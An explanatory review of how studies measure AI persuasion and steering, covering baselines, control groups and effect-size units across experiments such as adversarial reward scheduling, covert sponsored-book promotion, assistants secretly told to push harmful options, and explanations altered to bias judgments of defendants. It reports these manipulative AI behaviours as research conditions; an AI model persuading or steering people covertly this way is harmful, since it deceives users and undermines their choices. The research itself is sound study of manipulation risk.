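# Baselines and Effect Sizes in Claims That AI Can Influence People

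## How do researchers measure whether AI has influenced someone?

Researchers study how much chatbots and other AI systems change what people think and do, mostly through experiments. Some participants talk with a chatbot that argues for a position, and researchers compare their later opinions or choices with those of participants who had no such conversation. Developers and regulators use the results when they judge whether a model is dangerous. The results vary widely, sometimes within a single study.

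Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, randomly assigned 3,160 people to three groups. One group spent eight weeks with a chatbot that quietly argued against their view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up in ordinary use. The second had an unmodified chatbot. The third had the unmodified chatbot and then one conversation openly devoted to changing their mind. The stealth chatbot moved attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations (a unit explained below), and the overt conversation moved them by 0.36. On a yes-or-no question about the policy, the effects were 1 and 21 percentage points. The size of the gap therefore depends on the unit. The overt conversation was about 11 times as effective in standard deviations and about 21 times as effective in percentage points, though the second ratio is rough because the 1 is rounded.

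Researchers ran experiments on persuasion long before chatbots existed. *Persuasion* (DellaVigna and Gentzkow, 2009) reviews decades of them, including one that Harold Gosnell published in 1926. Gosnell gave 3,000 voters a card reminding them to register and gave no card to 2,700 others; 42% of the first group registered, compared with 33% of the second. Large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots, let researchers replace the card with a conversation and run it thousands of times. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, tested 19 models on 707 political issues with 76,977 UK adults.

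### A standard experiment

Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, used a design typical of the field. Each persuadee, meaning a person whose opinion the study tries to change, first rated a stance on UK policy from 0 to 100, with the average of three questions as the score. Software then assigned the persuadee at random to a persuasive conversation, with an AI or a human, or to an active control, which was a chat with an AI about a neutral, non-political subject. The persuasive conversations lasted a median of six exchanges and 14 minutes. Afterwards everyone rated the stance again. The effect is a difference between groups:

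effect = average second rating in the treated group − average second rating in the control group

By this measure, the AI systems moved opinion by an average of 13.9 percentage points (pp) across two of the studies. A percentage point here is one point on the 0 to 100 scale, so the figure shows how far the average position moved, not what share of people changed sides. The average would move by about this much if everyone moved 14 points, or if about one person in seven moved from 0 to 100 and the others didn't move at all.

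The first rating does not appear in the formula. Researchers use it mainly to estimate the difference between groups more precisely, by including it in a statistical model. This works because opinions before the conversation predict opinions after it. Control participants have a neutral chat so that both groups spend time typing to a chatbot. The comparison then separates the effect of the persuasive content from the effect of using a chatbot.

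Random assignment lets researchers attribute the difference between the groups to the conversation. They can't observe the same person both with and without the conversation, so they use the control group to estimate what the treated group would have thought without it. That works only if the groups were alike to begin with. People who choose to discuss politics with a chatbot may be more curious or more willing to change their minds than people who don't, so comparing the two would mix the effects of those traits with the effect of the conversation. Random assignment leaves only chance differences between the groups, which tend to shrink as the groups get larger.

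Dropouts can bias a comparison between groups. In the study by Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, between 3.5% and 5% of the people being persuaded left before the final measurement, and in two of the four experiments the dropout rate differed between groups. The researchers therefore recalculated the gap between AI and human persuaders under pessimistic assumptions about who had left, and it stayed positive.

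Chance differences between groups never vanish entirely, so researchers attach a confidence interval to each estimate. A 95% interval comes from a procedure that would capture the true effect in 95% of cases if the experiment were repeated many times. Suppose 40% of a control group supports some policy and 50% of a treated group does. With 100 people in each group, the interval around the 10-point difference runs from about −4 to +24, so the conversation may have had no effect or even reduced support. With 500 in each group it runs from 4 to 16, and with 5,000 from 8 to 12. Very large samples can give precise estimates of very small effects. For example, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues estimated that giving a model personal information about the user added 0.43 percentage points to its effect, with an interval from 0.22 to 0.64. The interval accounts only for chance, so a leading question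 or a biased sample can still put the whole interval in the wrong place.

### Why a before-and-after change misleads

Researchers need a control group because people's ratings can change between two surveys even when nothing has persuaded them. One reason is regression to the mean. A person's answer on a given day reflects partly their opinion and partly chance, such as a passing mood or a misread scale. People with very low first scores include many whose scores were lowered by chance. Chance usually won't lower their scores as much the second time, so their scores rise without any persuasion. The problem is acute when a chatbot argues against whatever view a person first expressed, as Kalla's stealth chatbot did, because regression and persuasion then move scores in the same direction. Kalla's group with the unmodified chatbot shows the change from regression alone.

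The same caution applies to conversion figures. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues found that 48% of people who at first opposed their assigned stance supported it after talking with an AI. This figure counts only people whose first scores were low, so some would have crossed the midpoint anyway. It is more informative to compare the 48% with the 24–34% for opponents who talked with the various groups of human persuaders, because both figures include the same drift.

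Researchers can measure how much people's answers change without any attempt at persuasion. Northwestern University's *Who is persuasive* (2025) describes a study in which people gave an opinion, read an argument against it written by another member of the public, and then gave their opinion again on an 11-point scale. Another 500 people answered twice without reading an argument. About 30% of the attempts at persuasion succeeded and about 11% seemed to backfire, but the researchers could not distinguish the backfires from measurement error. If random variation moves roughly as many answers toward an argument as away from it, part of the 30% may also be random variation.

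Asking the same question twice may also affect the second answer. People might repeat their first answer to look consistent, or think harder the second time. These effects cancel out if they are equal in both groups, but not if committing to a first answer makes people harder to persuade. Clifford, Sheagley and Piston concluded in 2021 that researchers could largely dismiss such worries. *Repeated measure designs in survey experiments* notes that their evidence came from six experiments, all on convenience samples of fairly professional survey-takers.

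A control group does much less to correct for experimenter demand, the tendency of participants to guess what the researchers hope to find and answer accordingly. Someone who hears the case for a policy for 14 minutes and is then asked the same question about it again can probably guess the study's purpose, while someone who chatted about a neutral subject has far fewer clues. Any wish to please the researchers would therefore inflate the treated group's ratings but not the control group's.

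The evidence on demand effects is mostly reassuring. Mummolo and Peterson (2018), in *Demand Effects in Survey Experiments*, repeated five well-known experimental designs with more than 12,000 respondents and told a random subset what the researchers expected. On average, this did not change the results. Offering money for the expected answer sometimes had an effect, but there was again no detectable effect on average across all the experiments. One possible explanation is inattention. Gaurav Sood, quoted in *Hey! Participants in survey experiments aren’t paying attention* (2019), observed that telling people the hypothesis did little to help them identify it afterwards, so many of them may never have taken it in. Reassurance that depends on inattention transfers poorly to AI studies, where participants typically spend several minutes answering a persuader.

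In *Measuring and Bounding Experimenter Demand*, de Quidt, Haushofer and Roth (2018) deliberately induced demand in 11 classic tasks and used the responses to set bounds on its influence, which averaged 0.13 standard deviations. In a later review, *How Serious Are Experimenter Demand Effects?*, de Quidt, Vesterlund and Wilson (2026) also judge that the likely impact is limited and that good design is normally sufficient. Still, 0.13 is nearly four times Kalla's stealth effect and a little over a third of the overt one. Because only the overt conversation makes its purpose clear, demand of that size could explain some of the gap between the two effects, but not most of it. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues also report that they could still detect an effect five to ten months later, which is hard to explain if participants were merely telling researchers what they seemed to want to hear.

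### Attitudes, choices and actions

"Influence" can refer to different outcomes. A stated attitude is an answer to a question, such as a rating of a policy. A choice in a task is a decision inside the experiment, such as which answer to give in a quiz. Consequential behaviour has an effect outside the experiment or requires the participant to give something up, such as signing a real petition or giving away money they could have kept.

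Published studies don't always keep these categories separate. Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel (2025), in *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models*, pooled 12 estimates from seven studies. Ten concerned attitudes, but two of those measured how effective readers thought a message was, not whether it changed their minds. One concerned an intention. The only estimate the researchers classed as behaviour was the rate at which people in a quiz complied with their persuader, though a reader who saw "behaviour" in a summary might well imagine votes or purchases.

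*Artificial Intelligence Can Persuade People to Take Political Actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) tested whether results on attitudes carry over to actions. In two experiments with 14,779 UK adults, an AI tried to persuade people to sign a real petition under their own name and email address. The control group talked with an AI about a neutral subject such as recycling. Persuasion raised the signing rate by 12.8 percentage points in the first experiment and 19.7 in the second. It also raised donations by 4.9% of the participant's bonus, about 8 pence, and added 2.3 clicks out of a possible 100 in a task where each click earned money for the cause. The effect on clicks depended partly on one petition about child poverty and was not statistically significant without it.

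The versions of the AI that changed attitudes most were not the ones that produced the most signatures. The correlation between the two effects was 0.05 across 15 combinations of model and instructions, and 0.18 across eight persuasion strategies. With so few points, these estimates are very imprecise (a rough 95% interval for the first is −0.5 to +0.5), so a moderate correlation remains possible. The strategy rankings are stronger evidence, because supplying facts about the issue was among the best strategies for changing attitudes but the worst of the eight for getting signatures. Its effect on signatures was 16.2 percentage points, compared with 23.7 for a mixture of all the strategies. An attitude result is therefore weak evidence about which system would get people to act.

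### One result in five units

In the invented experiment, the share in support was p_C = 40% in the control group and p_T = 50% in the treated group. The table gives this result in the five units that studies commonly use. It does the same for two other invented results, one starting from very low support and the other from very high support.

| Unit | Formula | 40% to 50% | 2% to 3% | 90% to 95% |
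|---|---|---|---|---|
| Percentage points | p_T − p_C | +10 pp | +1 pp | +5 pp |
| Relative change | (p_T − p_C) / p_C | +25% | +50% | +6% |
| Odds ratio | [p_T / (1 − p_T)] / [p_C / (1 − p_C)] | 1.50 | 1.52 | 2.11 |
| Persuasion rate | (p_T − p_C) / (1 − p_C) | 17% | 1% | 50% |
| Standardized effect (d) | Φ⁻¹(p_T) − Φ⁻¹(p_C) | 0.25 | 0.17 | 0.36 |

The first two rows report the same 10 points, one on their own and the other as a share of the original 40. Odds divide the share of people who support the policy by the share who don't. They are 50 to 50, or 1, in the treated group and 40 to 60, or 0.67, in the control group, so the conversation raised the odds by 50%. A headline writer would choose that figure and would quite likely turn it into "50% more likely to agree", which is wrong because treated people were 25% more likely to agree. A writer who wanted to calm readers could report from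 the same data that five out of six opponents did not change their minds.

That last figure comes from the persuasion rate, which compares the 10 points with the 60% who were still there to persuade. The version that DellaVigna and Gentzkow give also allows for people in the treated group who never received the message:

f = 100 × (y_T − y_C) / (e_T − e_C) × 1 / (1 − y_0)

Here y is the share of a group that adopts the behaviour, e is the share that received the message, and y_0 is the share that would adopt the behaviour with no message. Researchers often use the control group's share for y_0. Gosnell's cards raised registration from 33% to 42%, a persuasion rate of 9/67, or 13.4%. Correcting for exposure can greatly raise the rate. DellaVigna and Gentzkow imagine a mailing that raises turnout by 1 percentage point in a target group where 80% would have voted anyway and only a tenth received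 it. Its persuasion rate is 0.01 / (0.1 × 0.2), or 50%.

According to *Identifying the effect of persuasion* (2023), the usual measure does not in general estimate the true persuasion rate for any group of people. One reason is that the formula captures only the net change in support, so a rate of 17% does not necessarily mean that 17% of opponents changed their minds. Suppose that, in every 100 people, the conversation in the example put off 5 of the 40 supporters. For support to end at 50%, it must have won over 15 of the 60 opponents, which is 25%, but the formula still gives 17%.

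The standardized effect, d, puts results from different scales into a common unit. Its basic form is the difference between two group averages divided by the standard deviation of the outcome, a measure of how widely individual answers spread around their average. For a yes-or-no question a further step is necessary. The probit conversion assumes that everyone has some hidden degree of support, that these degrees follow a bell curve, and that people answer yes above a certain threshold. If 40% say yes, the threshold lies 0.25 standard deviations above the group's average; if 50% do, it lies exactly at the average. The average has therefore moved by 0.25. (Φ⁻¹ in the table is the function that turns a share into such a position on the curve.)

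Other conversions give different results. Scoring yes as 1 and no as 0 and applying the basic formula gives 0.20, and converting through the odds ratio gives 0.22. Real data also don't have to follow the bell curve. Under the probit assumption, a shift of 0.36 standard deviations can move a yes-or-no question by at most 14 percentage points, but Kalla reports 21. Answers to the policy question evidently moved more than expected from the change in the broader measure of attitudes.

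Some of the most quotable percentages in this research compare two effects with each other. They are accurate, but readers also need the absolute difference to know how much is at stake. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues found that conversation with one model was 41% more persuasive than a written message from it. The difference was 2.94 percentage points (pp), which implies that the message moved opinion by about 7 pp and the conversation by about 10. LSE's publicity for the same study, *Chatbots can influence political views*, reported that chatbots with special training in persuasion were "up to 51 per cent more convincing". That training raised one small open model's effect by roughly that proportion, from about 6 to about 9 pp, but the average gain for leading commercial models was 0.63 pp. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues describe AI as more than three times as effective as professional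 fundraisers at raising money for Save the Children. Each participant had a £1 bonus to give from, and the difference was just under 15 pence per person.

### What a standardized effect leaves out

Because d is the change in opinion divided by a standard deviation, it depends on how much opinions vary within a sample. If a conversation moves ratings by 5 points on the 0 to 100 scale, d is 0.25 among people with broadly similar views, whose ratings have a standard deviation of 20, and 0.14 in a polarized sample with a standard deviation of 35. A researcher who recruited only undecided people would therefore report nearly twice the effect for the same 5-point shift. More careful measurement also raises d, because averaging several questions removes some of the random noise in the answers and so reduces their spread. None of the seven studies that Hölbling and colleagues pooled had reported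 a standardized effect, so the team calculated each one from other statistics. The studies' outcome measures included five-point scales, 101-point scales and a yes-or-no outcome.

Researchers often label values of d using a convention from the psychologist Jacob Cohen: 0.2 is small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large. The labels describe how much two groups overlap. How much an effect matters depends on what changed, for how many people and at what cost, which d doesn't measure. In the second petition experiment, persuasion raised support for the petitions by 0.15 standard deviations, below Cohen's mark for a small effect, but the same conversations raised the share of people who signed by 19.7 percentage points.

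## When AI steers people's choices, is chance the right comparison?

Some experiments on influence have no control group. Instead, researchers compare how often people choose a target option with a chance baseline, which is how often people would choose it if they picked at random. With two options, that baseline is 50%. This comparison is common in studies of steering, in which an AI system arranges rewards, information or advice so that people choose the target more often.

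The widely repeated figure that AI can steer people about 70% of the time comes from *Adversarial vulnerabilities of human decision-making* (Dezfouli, Nock and Dayan, 2020). Each participant chose 100 times between two squares. A smiling face after a choice meant that the person had won a cent, and a sad face meant that they had won nothing. Before each choice, a computer program decided whether each square would pay. The program was designed to get people to choose one particular square as often as possible. It had to place exactly 25 rewards on each square over the session, so it could control only when a square would pay, not how often.

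Dezfouli and colleagues first trained a neural network to imitate human choices, using data from 484 people who had done the task with no program working against them. The network estimates how likely a person is to choose each square next, given their choices and rewards so far. The researchers then trained a second network, the adversary, by reinforcement learning, which is trial and error guided by a score. The adversary allotted rewards to the imitation network and scored whenever that network chose the target. Training ran for hundreds of thousands of steps, far more than real people would have been willing to do. Then 157 people from Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks, played against the trained adversary. The imitation network followed each person's choices and gave the adversary a running summary.

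These people chose the target 70% of the time, compared with the 76.4% predicted by the simulation. The researchers suggest that the people who supplied the training data may have differed from those who took the test. The 70% is a share of choices, not of people. By chance, 50 of every 100 choices would have gone to the target, so the adversary added about 20.

Simulations show how the adversary did this. It often began by rewarding the target several times in a row. Once the simulated person had settled on the target, the adversary rewarded it only now and then, saving rewards for later. It also placed the other square's rewards where the person was unlikely to collect them. If the person strayed, it briefly rewarded the target more often. Some simulated people tended to try the other square once, win nothing and go straight back to the target. For them, the adversary put a reward on the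 other square just after they had left it.

### Errors and investments

The same paper describes two more tasks, and neither uses chance as its baseline. In one, people saw 350 shapes and had to press the space bar for the common kind (90% of them) but not for the rare kind. When the adversary decided where the rare shapes appeared in the sequence, people made 11.7 errors on average, compared with 9.5 when the order was random. That is 23% more errors, or about two extra in 350 attempts.

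This comparison is weaker than a randomized one. The 770 people who saw the random order had supplied the training data for the imitation network, and the 139 who faced the adversary came later, so some of the gap may reflect differences between the two groups. But the researchers excluded anyone with 32 or more errors from both groups, which would hide part of the effect if the adversary pushed some people over that limit. The adversary in this task did not react to individuals. It spread the rare shapes across the session but put more of them towards the end, when people make more mistakes. A researcher could have written such a schedule by hand, but Dezfouli and colleagues did not test one.

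The third task was an investment game with ten rounds. In each round the participant received 20 units, worth a cent each, and could send any part of them to a partner, played by the adversary. The researchers tripled the amount sent, and the adversary then chose how much to return. One version of the adversary was designed to earn as much as possible, and it earned significantly more than a partner that repaid at random. Another was designed to equalize the two players' earnings, and it left a significantly smaller gap than the random partner did.

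A random partner is easy to beat. A partner that repaid at random for nine rounds and kept everything in the tenth would also earn more than a fully random one, because no later investment depends on the last repayment. A simple formula can equalize earnings without a neural network. If the participant invests x units, with x at least 5, and the partner repays 2x − 10, both finish the round with the same amount. The adversary may well do better than this formula, since it also made generous early repayments that encouraged cautious people to invest, but measuring the difference would require a group that faced the formula.

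### What a hand-written rule achieved

Researchers have tested simpler methods on the task with two squares. Dezfouli and colleagues adapted the task from the Choice Engineering Competition. *From choice architecture to choice engineering* (Dan and Loewenstein, 2019) announced the competition as a test of whether mathematical models of choice can steer people better than psychological rules of thumb. Entrants worked under the same constraint of 100 choices, with 25 rewards on each option. In one track they submitted fixed schedules that were the same for everyone, and in the other they submitted programs that reacted to each person's choices. The organizers tested the entries on 3,521 people from Mechanical Turk, each of whom faced one entry.

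The best entry was a hand-written rule called RaCaS, which Shani-Narkiss, Eitam and Amsalem based on the idea that people like regularity (*Using an algorithmic approach to shape human decision-making through attraction to patterns*, 2025). For the first 11 choices, every second click on the target earned a reward. After that, every third click did, then every fourth, then every fifth, so a person who stuck with the target could work out each pattern in turn. A click on the other option halted the pattern. The rule released the other option's rewards mainly when the person seemed committed to the target, and left the rest for the end. In *Behind RaCaS*, the designers write that the idea was very simple but the code became more complex than they had expected.

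People who faced this rule chose the target 69.8% of the time, nearly the same rate as with the neural network. The rule also worked similarly, rewarding the target early and placing rewards for the other option where people would miss them.

Shani-Narkiss and colleagues report a standardized effect (d) of 1.16, which they contrast with a corrected average of 0.04 for nudges, small changes in how a choice is presented. The 1.16 appears to measure the difference from 50%, the level expected by chance. They also compared two versions of the rule with the best fixed schedule, a list of rewards written in advance with no information about the person. One version outperformed the schedule by 3 to 8 percentage points and the other by 2 to 7 (95% intervals). The test statistics imply a d of roughly 0.4 for this advantage, about a third of 1.16. The margins also imply that the schedule reached about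 65%, so it accounts for about three-quarters of the rule's 20-point gain over chance.

The organizers' own paper seems to contradict the victory of a hand-written rule. In *Behavior engineering using quantitative reinforcement learning models*, Dan, Plonsky and Loewenstein (2025) conclude that designs based on quantitative models were the most successful, and Technion UK (2025) publicized the result as evidence that mathematical models can be more effective than psychological intuition. The two papers probably cover different tracks. The organizers had planned to judge fixed schedules and reactive programs separately, and a 2023 preprint on the competition describes the fixed track. The hand-written rule was a reactive program. The same team also entered two fixed schedules, but neither was the best of its kind.

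Models have a natural advantage in the fixed track. About 6 × 10⁴⁶ schedules satisfy the constraint, and a designer with a model of choice can have a computer search for a good one. Someone with only a rule of thumb can't search in this way. A reactive program can correct itself when a person strays, so it may need a less exact theory of how people choose. The model does have to be right, though. Dan and Loewenstein simulated people who followed one standard model of learning, and a fixed schedule designed for that model brought them to the target 64% of the time. A schedule designed for a different model managed 53%, slightly worse than the 55% from simply putting all the target's rewards first and all the other option's rewards last. (A reactive program designed for the right model reached 70%. These figures describe simulated learners, and their resemblance to the human results is a coincidence.)

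No experiment has directly compared the neural network with the hand-written rule. The two studies used nearly the same task, recruited through the same website and paid the same one cent per reward, but they tested different people at different times, and Dezfouli and colleagues changed the introductory pages. Even if those differences had no effect, chance differences between the samples would make the comparison imprecise. If choices varied equally in both studies, a rough 95% interval for the network's advantage runs from −3 to +4 percentage points. A stronger test would randomly assign people from one pool to the network, the rule, the best fixed schedule or a random allotment of rewards.

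The network would still have an advantage in a tie, because Dezfouli and colleagues applied one general procedure to three tasks and needed only data, while Shani-Narkiss and colleagues needed an idea about human psychology and a task that suited it. There is also some evidence that the human data mattered. Against the researchers' imitation of people, an adversary trained on a simple mathematical learner reached only 58.1%, compared with 76.4% for the adversary trained on that imitation. Steering could still do harm, since a method that anyone can write by hand is easier to misuse. But a tie would mean that the 70% is not evidence of an ability unique to AI.

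### A measure that takes the baseline into account

The formula for the persuasion rate also works with a baseline other than a control group:

rescaled effect = (p − p₀) / (1 − p₀)

Here p is the share of choices that went to the target, and p₀ is the share under the comparison method. The result is 0 if the AI does as well as the comparison method, 1 if everyone always chooses the target, and negative if the AI does worse.

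The neural network's effect measured from chance is (0.70 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 0.40, meaning that it redirected 40% of the choices that would otherwise have gone elsewhere. The effect is (0.70 − 0.65) / (1 − 0.65) = 0.14 when measured from the best fixed schedule, and (0.70 − 0.698) / (1 − 0.698) = 0.007 when measured from the hand-written rule. All three figures describe the same 70% result, but the last two are more uncertain because they compare separate studies.

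The measure is also useful when studies offer different numbers of options. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) had 2,012 regular e-book readers choose a book from a large catalogue. The researchers secretly marked a random fifth of the books as sponsored. Some participants used an ordinary search page that ranked sponsored books near the top. Others talked with a chatbot that showed sponsored books first. For some participants the chatbot described these books neutrally, and for others it tried to persuade them to choose one. The next table gives the results rescaled with two different baselines, first chance (20%) and then the neutral chatbot.

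| How participants chose a book | Chose a sponsored book | Rescaled from chance (20%) | Rescaled from neutral chatbot (26.8%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search page, sponsored books near the top | 22.4% | 3% | −6% |
| Neutral chatbot, sponsored books first | 26.8% | 9% | 0% |
| Persuasive chatbot | 61.2% | 52% | 47% |
| Persuasive chatbot with warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 44% | 39% |
| Persuasive chatbot told to hide its intent | 40.7% | 26% | 19% |

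The persuasive chatbot's 61.2% is lower than the neural network's 70%, but chance was 20% for the chatbot and 50% for the network, so the chatbot's rescaled effect from chance is larger (52% compared with 40%). The choice of baseline also matters much less for the chatbot. The simple method in its study, putting sponsored books first, had little effect, so the chatbot's effect is near 50% against either baseline. Salvi and colleagues also assigned people to these methods at random within each of their two experiments, which makes the comparison between the neutral and persuasive chatbots more trustworthy than the one between the neural network and the hand-written rule.

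### When people already have a preference

Chance describes what people would do if they had no preference, and people usually have one. Suppose an AI system recommends the more popular of two phones and 70% of customers buy it. If 60% would have bought it anyway, the rescaled effect is 25%, not the 40% we would get by comparing with chance (50%). If the system instead recommends a phone that only 20% would have bought, and 70% buy it, the effect is 63%.

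One remedy is to pick the target at random. In the book study, a bestseller was as likely to be sponsored as an obscure title, so popularity cancels out on average and 20% is a fair estimate of how often people would choose the target without promotion. The same remedy works when people choose between two squares. If they click the left square 55% of the time out of habit and it is always the target, the habit looks like 5 points of steering. If the target is on the left for half the participants and on the right for the others, the average baseline is 50%.

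Researchers studying harmful choices can't pick target options at random, because they have to decide in advance which options are harmful. They need a control group instead. In *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation* (2025), Sabour, Liu and colleagues gave 233 people hypothetical decisions, either about purchases such as a fitness tracker or about emotional problems such as a conflict with a friend. Each decision had one good option and three harmful ones. Participants rated the options, discussed them with an AI assistant for at least ten turns and rated them again. The researchers treated the top-rated option as the person's choice. A neutral assistant tried to help, a manipulative one had secret instructions to promote a particular harmful option, and a third had the same instructions plus a list of 11 psychological tactics.

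People switched to a harmful option, including from one harmful option to another, in 61.4% of purchase decisions with the manipulative assistant and 28.3% with the neutral one. (These figures come from the paper's detailed results. Its abstract gives 62.3% and 35.8%, a difference of about 26 percentage points instead of 33.) For emotional problems, the shares were 42.3% and 12.8%. The rescaled effects are 46% for purchases and 34% for emotional problems. Adding the list of tactics made no detectable difference to how often people switched (59.6% for purchases and 41.5% for emotional problems), so here too a simple method did about as well as an elaborate one.

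Chance would have been a misleading baseline for this study. If people picked one of the four options at random before the conversation and again after it, they would move from the good option to a harmful one in 3 cases out of 16 and from one harmful option to another in 6 out of 16, for a total of 56%. Against this baseline, the manipulative assistant's 61.4% would look trivial, and its 42.3% would suggest that it protected people from harm. Real people often keep their first choice, so the results with the neutral assistant give a far better idea of what they would have done without manipulation.

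The neutral assistant, however, gave good advice, so it was not a passive control. Before the conversations about purchases, people in all groups rated the best option between 6 and 6.5 out of 10. The neutral assistant raised that rating by 1.0 and the manipulative one lowered it by 0.6, so more than half of the 1.6-point gap came from the neutral assistant's help. Ratings of the harmful option that the manipulative assistant was promoting show the effect of manipulation more clearly. They rose by 1.5 points with that assistant and by 0.2 with the neutral one. A group with no assistant would have separated the effect of good advice from that of manipulation, but the study had none. The study was also small, with about 40 people for each combination of assistant and subject. Each person made three decisions, which the main tests treated as if they came from different people. A further analysis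 that allowed for this still found a clear effect.

An AI system can also steer people without changing its recommendation. In *Utilizing Human Behavior Modeling to Manipulate Explanations in AI-Assisted Decision Making* (2024), Li and Yin altered the explanations that came with a recommendation, such as how heavily a prediction about someone's income relied on their age or occupation. Using a method similar to that of Dezfouli and colleagues, they trained a network to predict people's decisions from the recommendation and the explanation. A computer then searched for explanations that still supported the original recommendation but would push decisions in a chosen direction. In one test, the researchers tried to make people's judgments less fair, for example by pushing them to predict that Black defendants would reoffend and white defendants would not.

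The comparison groups saw the same recommendations with ordinary explanations. This was a sensible baseline, because people's judgments can differ between groups of defendants even with unaltered explanations. The researchers measured unfairness on four tasks, using gaps in false positives and in false negatives. They report a significant increase in the false-positive gap on two tasks and in the false-negative gap on one other task, so the evidence is mixed. Participants did not rate the altered explanations as less useful or less transparent. When the researchers used the same method to make decisions more accurate, they succeeded on three of the four tasks. They did not test randomly altered explanations, so it is hard to tell how much of the effect came from the model of human behavior and how much from changing the explanation at all.

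### What the steering cost people

In the task with two squares, neither option was better overall, so people gave up very little by choosing the target. Those who faced the hand-written rule collected about 25 rewards on average, worth 25 cents, which is what random clicking would have earned. Those who divided their choices fairly evenly collected 28. Being steered therefore cost about 3 cents, and perhaps less, since people who explore more may differ in other ways. The participants' choices were also reasonable, because the rule had hidden many of the other option's rewards, so in their experience the target paid more per click.

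The 70% figure is limited evidence about important decisions, because the stakes were low and people had little reason to check whether the other square was any good. But the constraint on rewards made steering harder, because the adversary could never make the target more generous overall, whereas a company that wants people to choose its product can also cut the price. Losses could be larger in the investment game, where someone who invested everything in all ten rounds and got nothing back would have lost $2. The decisions in the study by Sabour and colleagues were hypothetical, so participants lost nothing by choosing badly.

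To test whether people valued the books the chatbot had promoted, Salvi and colleagues let participants keep the book they had chosen or take $1 instead. Between 30% and 39% of each group kept the book, with no significant difference between the groups, so people who had talked with a persuasive chatbot seemed to value their choice about as much as the others did. The researchers then revealed which books were sponsored and let everyone decide again. The share who kept their book fell by about 5 percentage points in the groups with a persuasive chatbot, by 3.2 with the neutral chatbot and by 1.2 with the search page.

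## What would ordinary information or advertising have achieved?

A neutral control group can show that talking with an AI changed people's opinions, but not how much of the change depended on the AI. A leaflet with the same arguments might have worked too. To find out, researchers need a comparison group that receives another form of persuasion.

In an invented experiment, 50% of one group support a policy after an AI argues for it. The table compares this group with four others in the same experiment.

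| Comparison group | Support | AI's effect | Question answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| No contact | 39% | 11 pp | Does the whole experience, including time spent with a chatbot, change opinions? |
| Neutral chat with an AI | 40% | 10 pp | Does the persuasive content change opinions? |
| Static text with the same facts | 46% | 4 pp | Does it help to deliver the facts in a conversation? |
| Campaign video | 47% | 3 pp | Would a campaign gain by replacing its video with a chatbot? |

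All four effects are correct, but which one is relevant depends on the question. The neutral chat is the right baseline for testing whether chatbots can change minds at all, and the text or video for testing whether they give propagandists a new power. The video is the more practical comparison, but any difference in effect is harder to explain because a video and a chat differ in length, medium, speaker and arguments.

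If an AI wrote the static text used as a baseline, the comparison shows what conversation adds rather than what AI adds. For example, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues found a 41% advantage for conversation over a static message written by the same model. However, *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* reports that several kinds of AI persuasion moved attitudes by 2.5 to 4 percentage points, with no clear evidence that interaction or tailoring worked better than a single generic message.

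### Google DeepMind's information cards

*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) compared Google's Gemini 3 Pro with a non-AI alternative. The Google DeepMind team recruited 10,101 people in the UK, the US and India. Each participant considered a public policy, divided a hypothetical sum between a safe fund and a risky one, or chose between two fictitious health supplements. Participants gave their view on a 0 to 100 scale before and after receiving one-sided information.

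The researchers randomly assigned about a third of participants to each source of information. One group turned over six cards on screen, all favoring the same option. Another talked for at least five exchanges with an AI that had a hidden goal but was told not to deceive or invent information. The last group talked with an AI that was explicitly told to use manipulative tactics.

The researchers counted a belief as "flipped" if someone who had leaned against the promoted option crossed the midpoint of the scale. They counted it as "strengthened" if someone who was neutral or already leaned towards that option moved at least halfway to the end. They then gave people chances to act. The table shows the share of people with each outcome, calculated from the study's counts. An asterisk marks a statistically significant difference from the cards.

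| Outcome | Cards | AI with a goal | AI told to manipulate |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Policy:** flipped | 31% | 46%* | 49%* |
| Strengthened | 47% | 55%* | 56%* |
| Signed a petition | 34% | 39%* | 40%* |
| Donated from bonus | 12% | 15% | 15% |
| **Finance:** flipped | 35% | 62%* | 65%* |
| Strengthened | 17% | 42%* | 49%* |
| Asked to see an adviser | 17% | 19% | 20% |
| Staked bonus on chosen funds | 52% | 60%* | 62%* |
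| **Health:** flipped | 46% | 41% | 55%* |
| Strengthened | 58% | 50%* | 59% |
| Asked to see an adviser | 20% | 21% | 21% |
| Gave up bonus for a trial | 10% | 10% | 11% |

The AI clearly outperformed the cards on beliefs about policy and finance. In health, the AI with a goal did worse than the cards at strengthening beliefs, and only the AI with manipulative instructions flipped more beliefs than the cards did. The effects on behaviour were smaller everywhere, at most 10 percentage points. Some of the behaviours are also weak signs of harm, since asking to see a financial adviser, for example, could protect someone from a bad investment.

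Akbulut and colleagues report these results as odds ratios, which makes the differences look larger. The largest, 4.76, is for strengthened beliefs in finance, where the shares were 49% with the AI and 17% with the cards. Their conclusion that the AI was most effective in finance and least effective in health depends heavily on the cards. With manipulative instructions, the AI strengthened beliefs in 56% of cases in policy, 49% in finance and 59% in health. Finance had the lowest share, and its odds ratio is high because the finance cards strengthened beliefs so rarely. The researchers acknowledge that the cards were unusually effective in health, perhaps because they were presented as reviews from a focus group and not as analysts' opinions. Flipped beliefs are better evidence that finance is different, since the AI itself flipped beliefs most often there.

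The health result also doesn't show that the AI had no effect. Nearly half of the people who read cards against their preferred supplement changed their preference. The cards and the AI may both have been persuasive, to about the same degree, or many of those people may have had weak preferences that would have changed anyway. Including a group with a neutral task would have distinguished these possibilities, but the study had no such group.

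Participants in India also differed significantly from those in the UK or the US in 22 of 24 comparisons. For example, they were more likely to take the actions in policy and health, even though fewer of them strengthened their beliefs. But these comparisons pool all three groups, including the people who read cards, so they don't show whether the AI's advantage over the cards varied by country.

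### More manipulation, similar results

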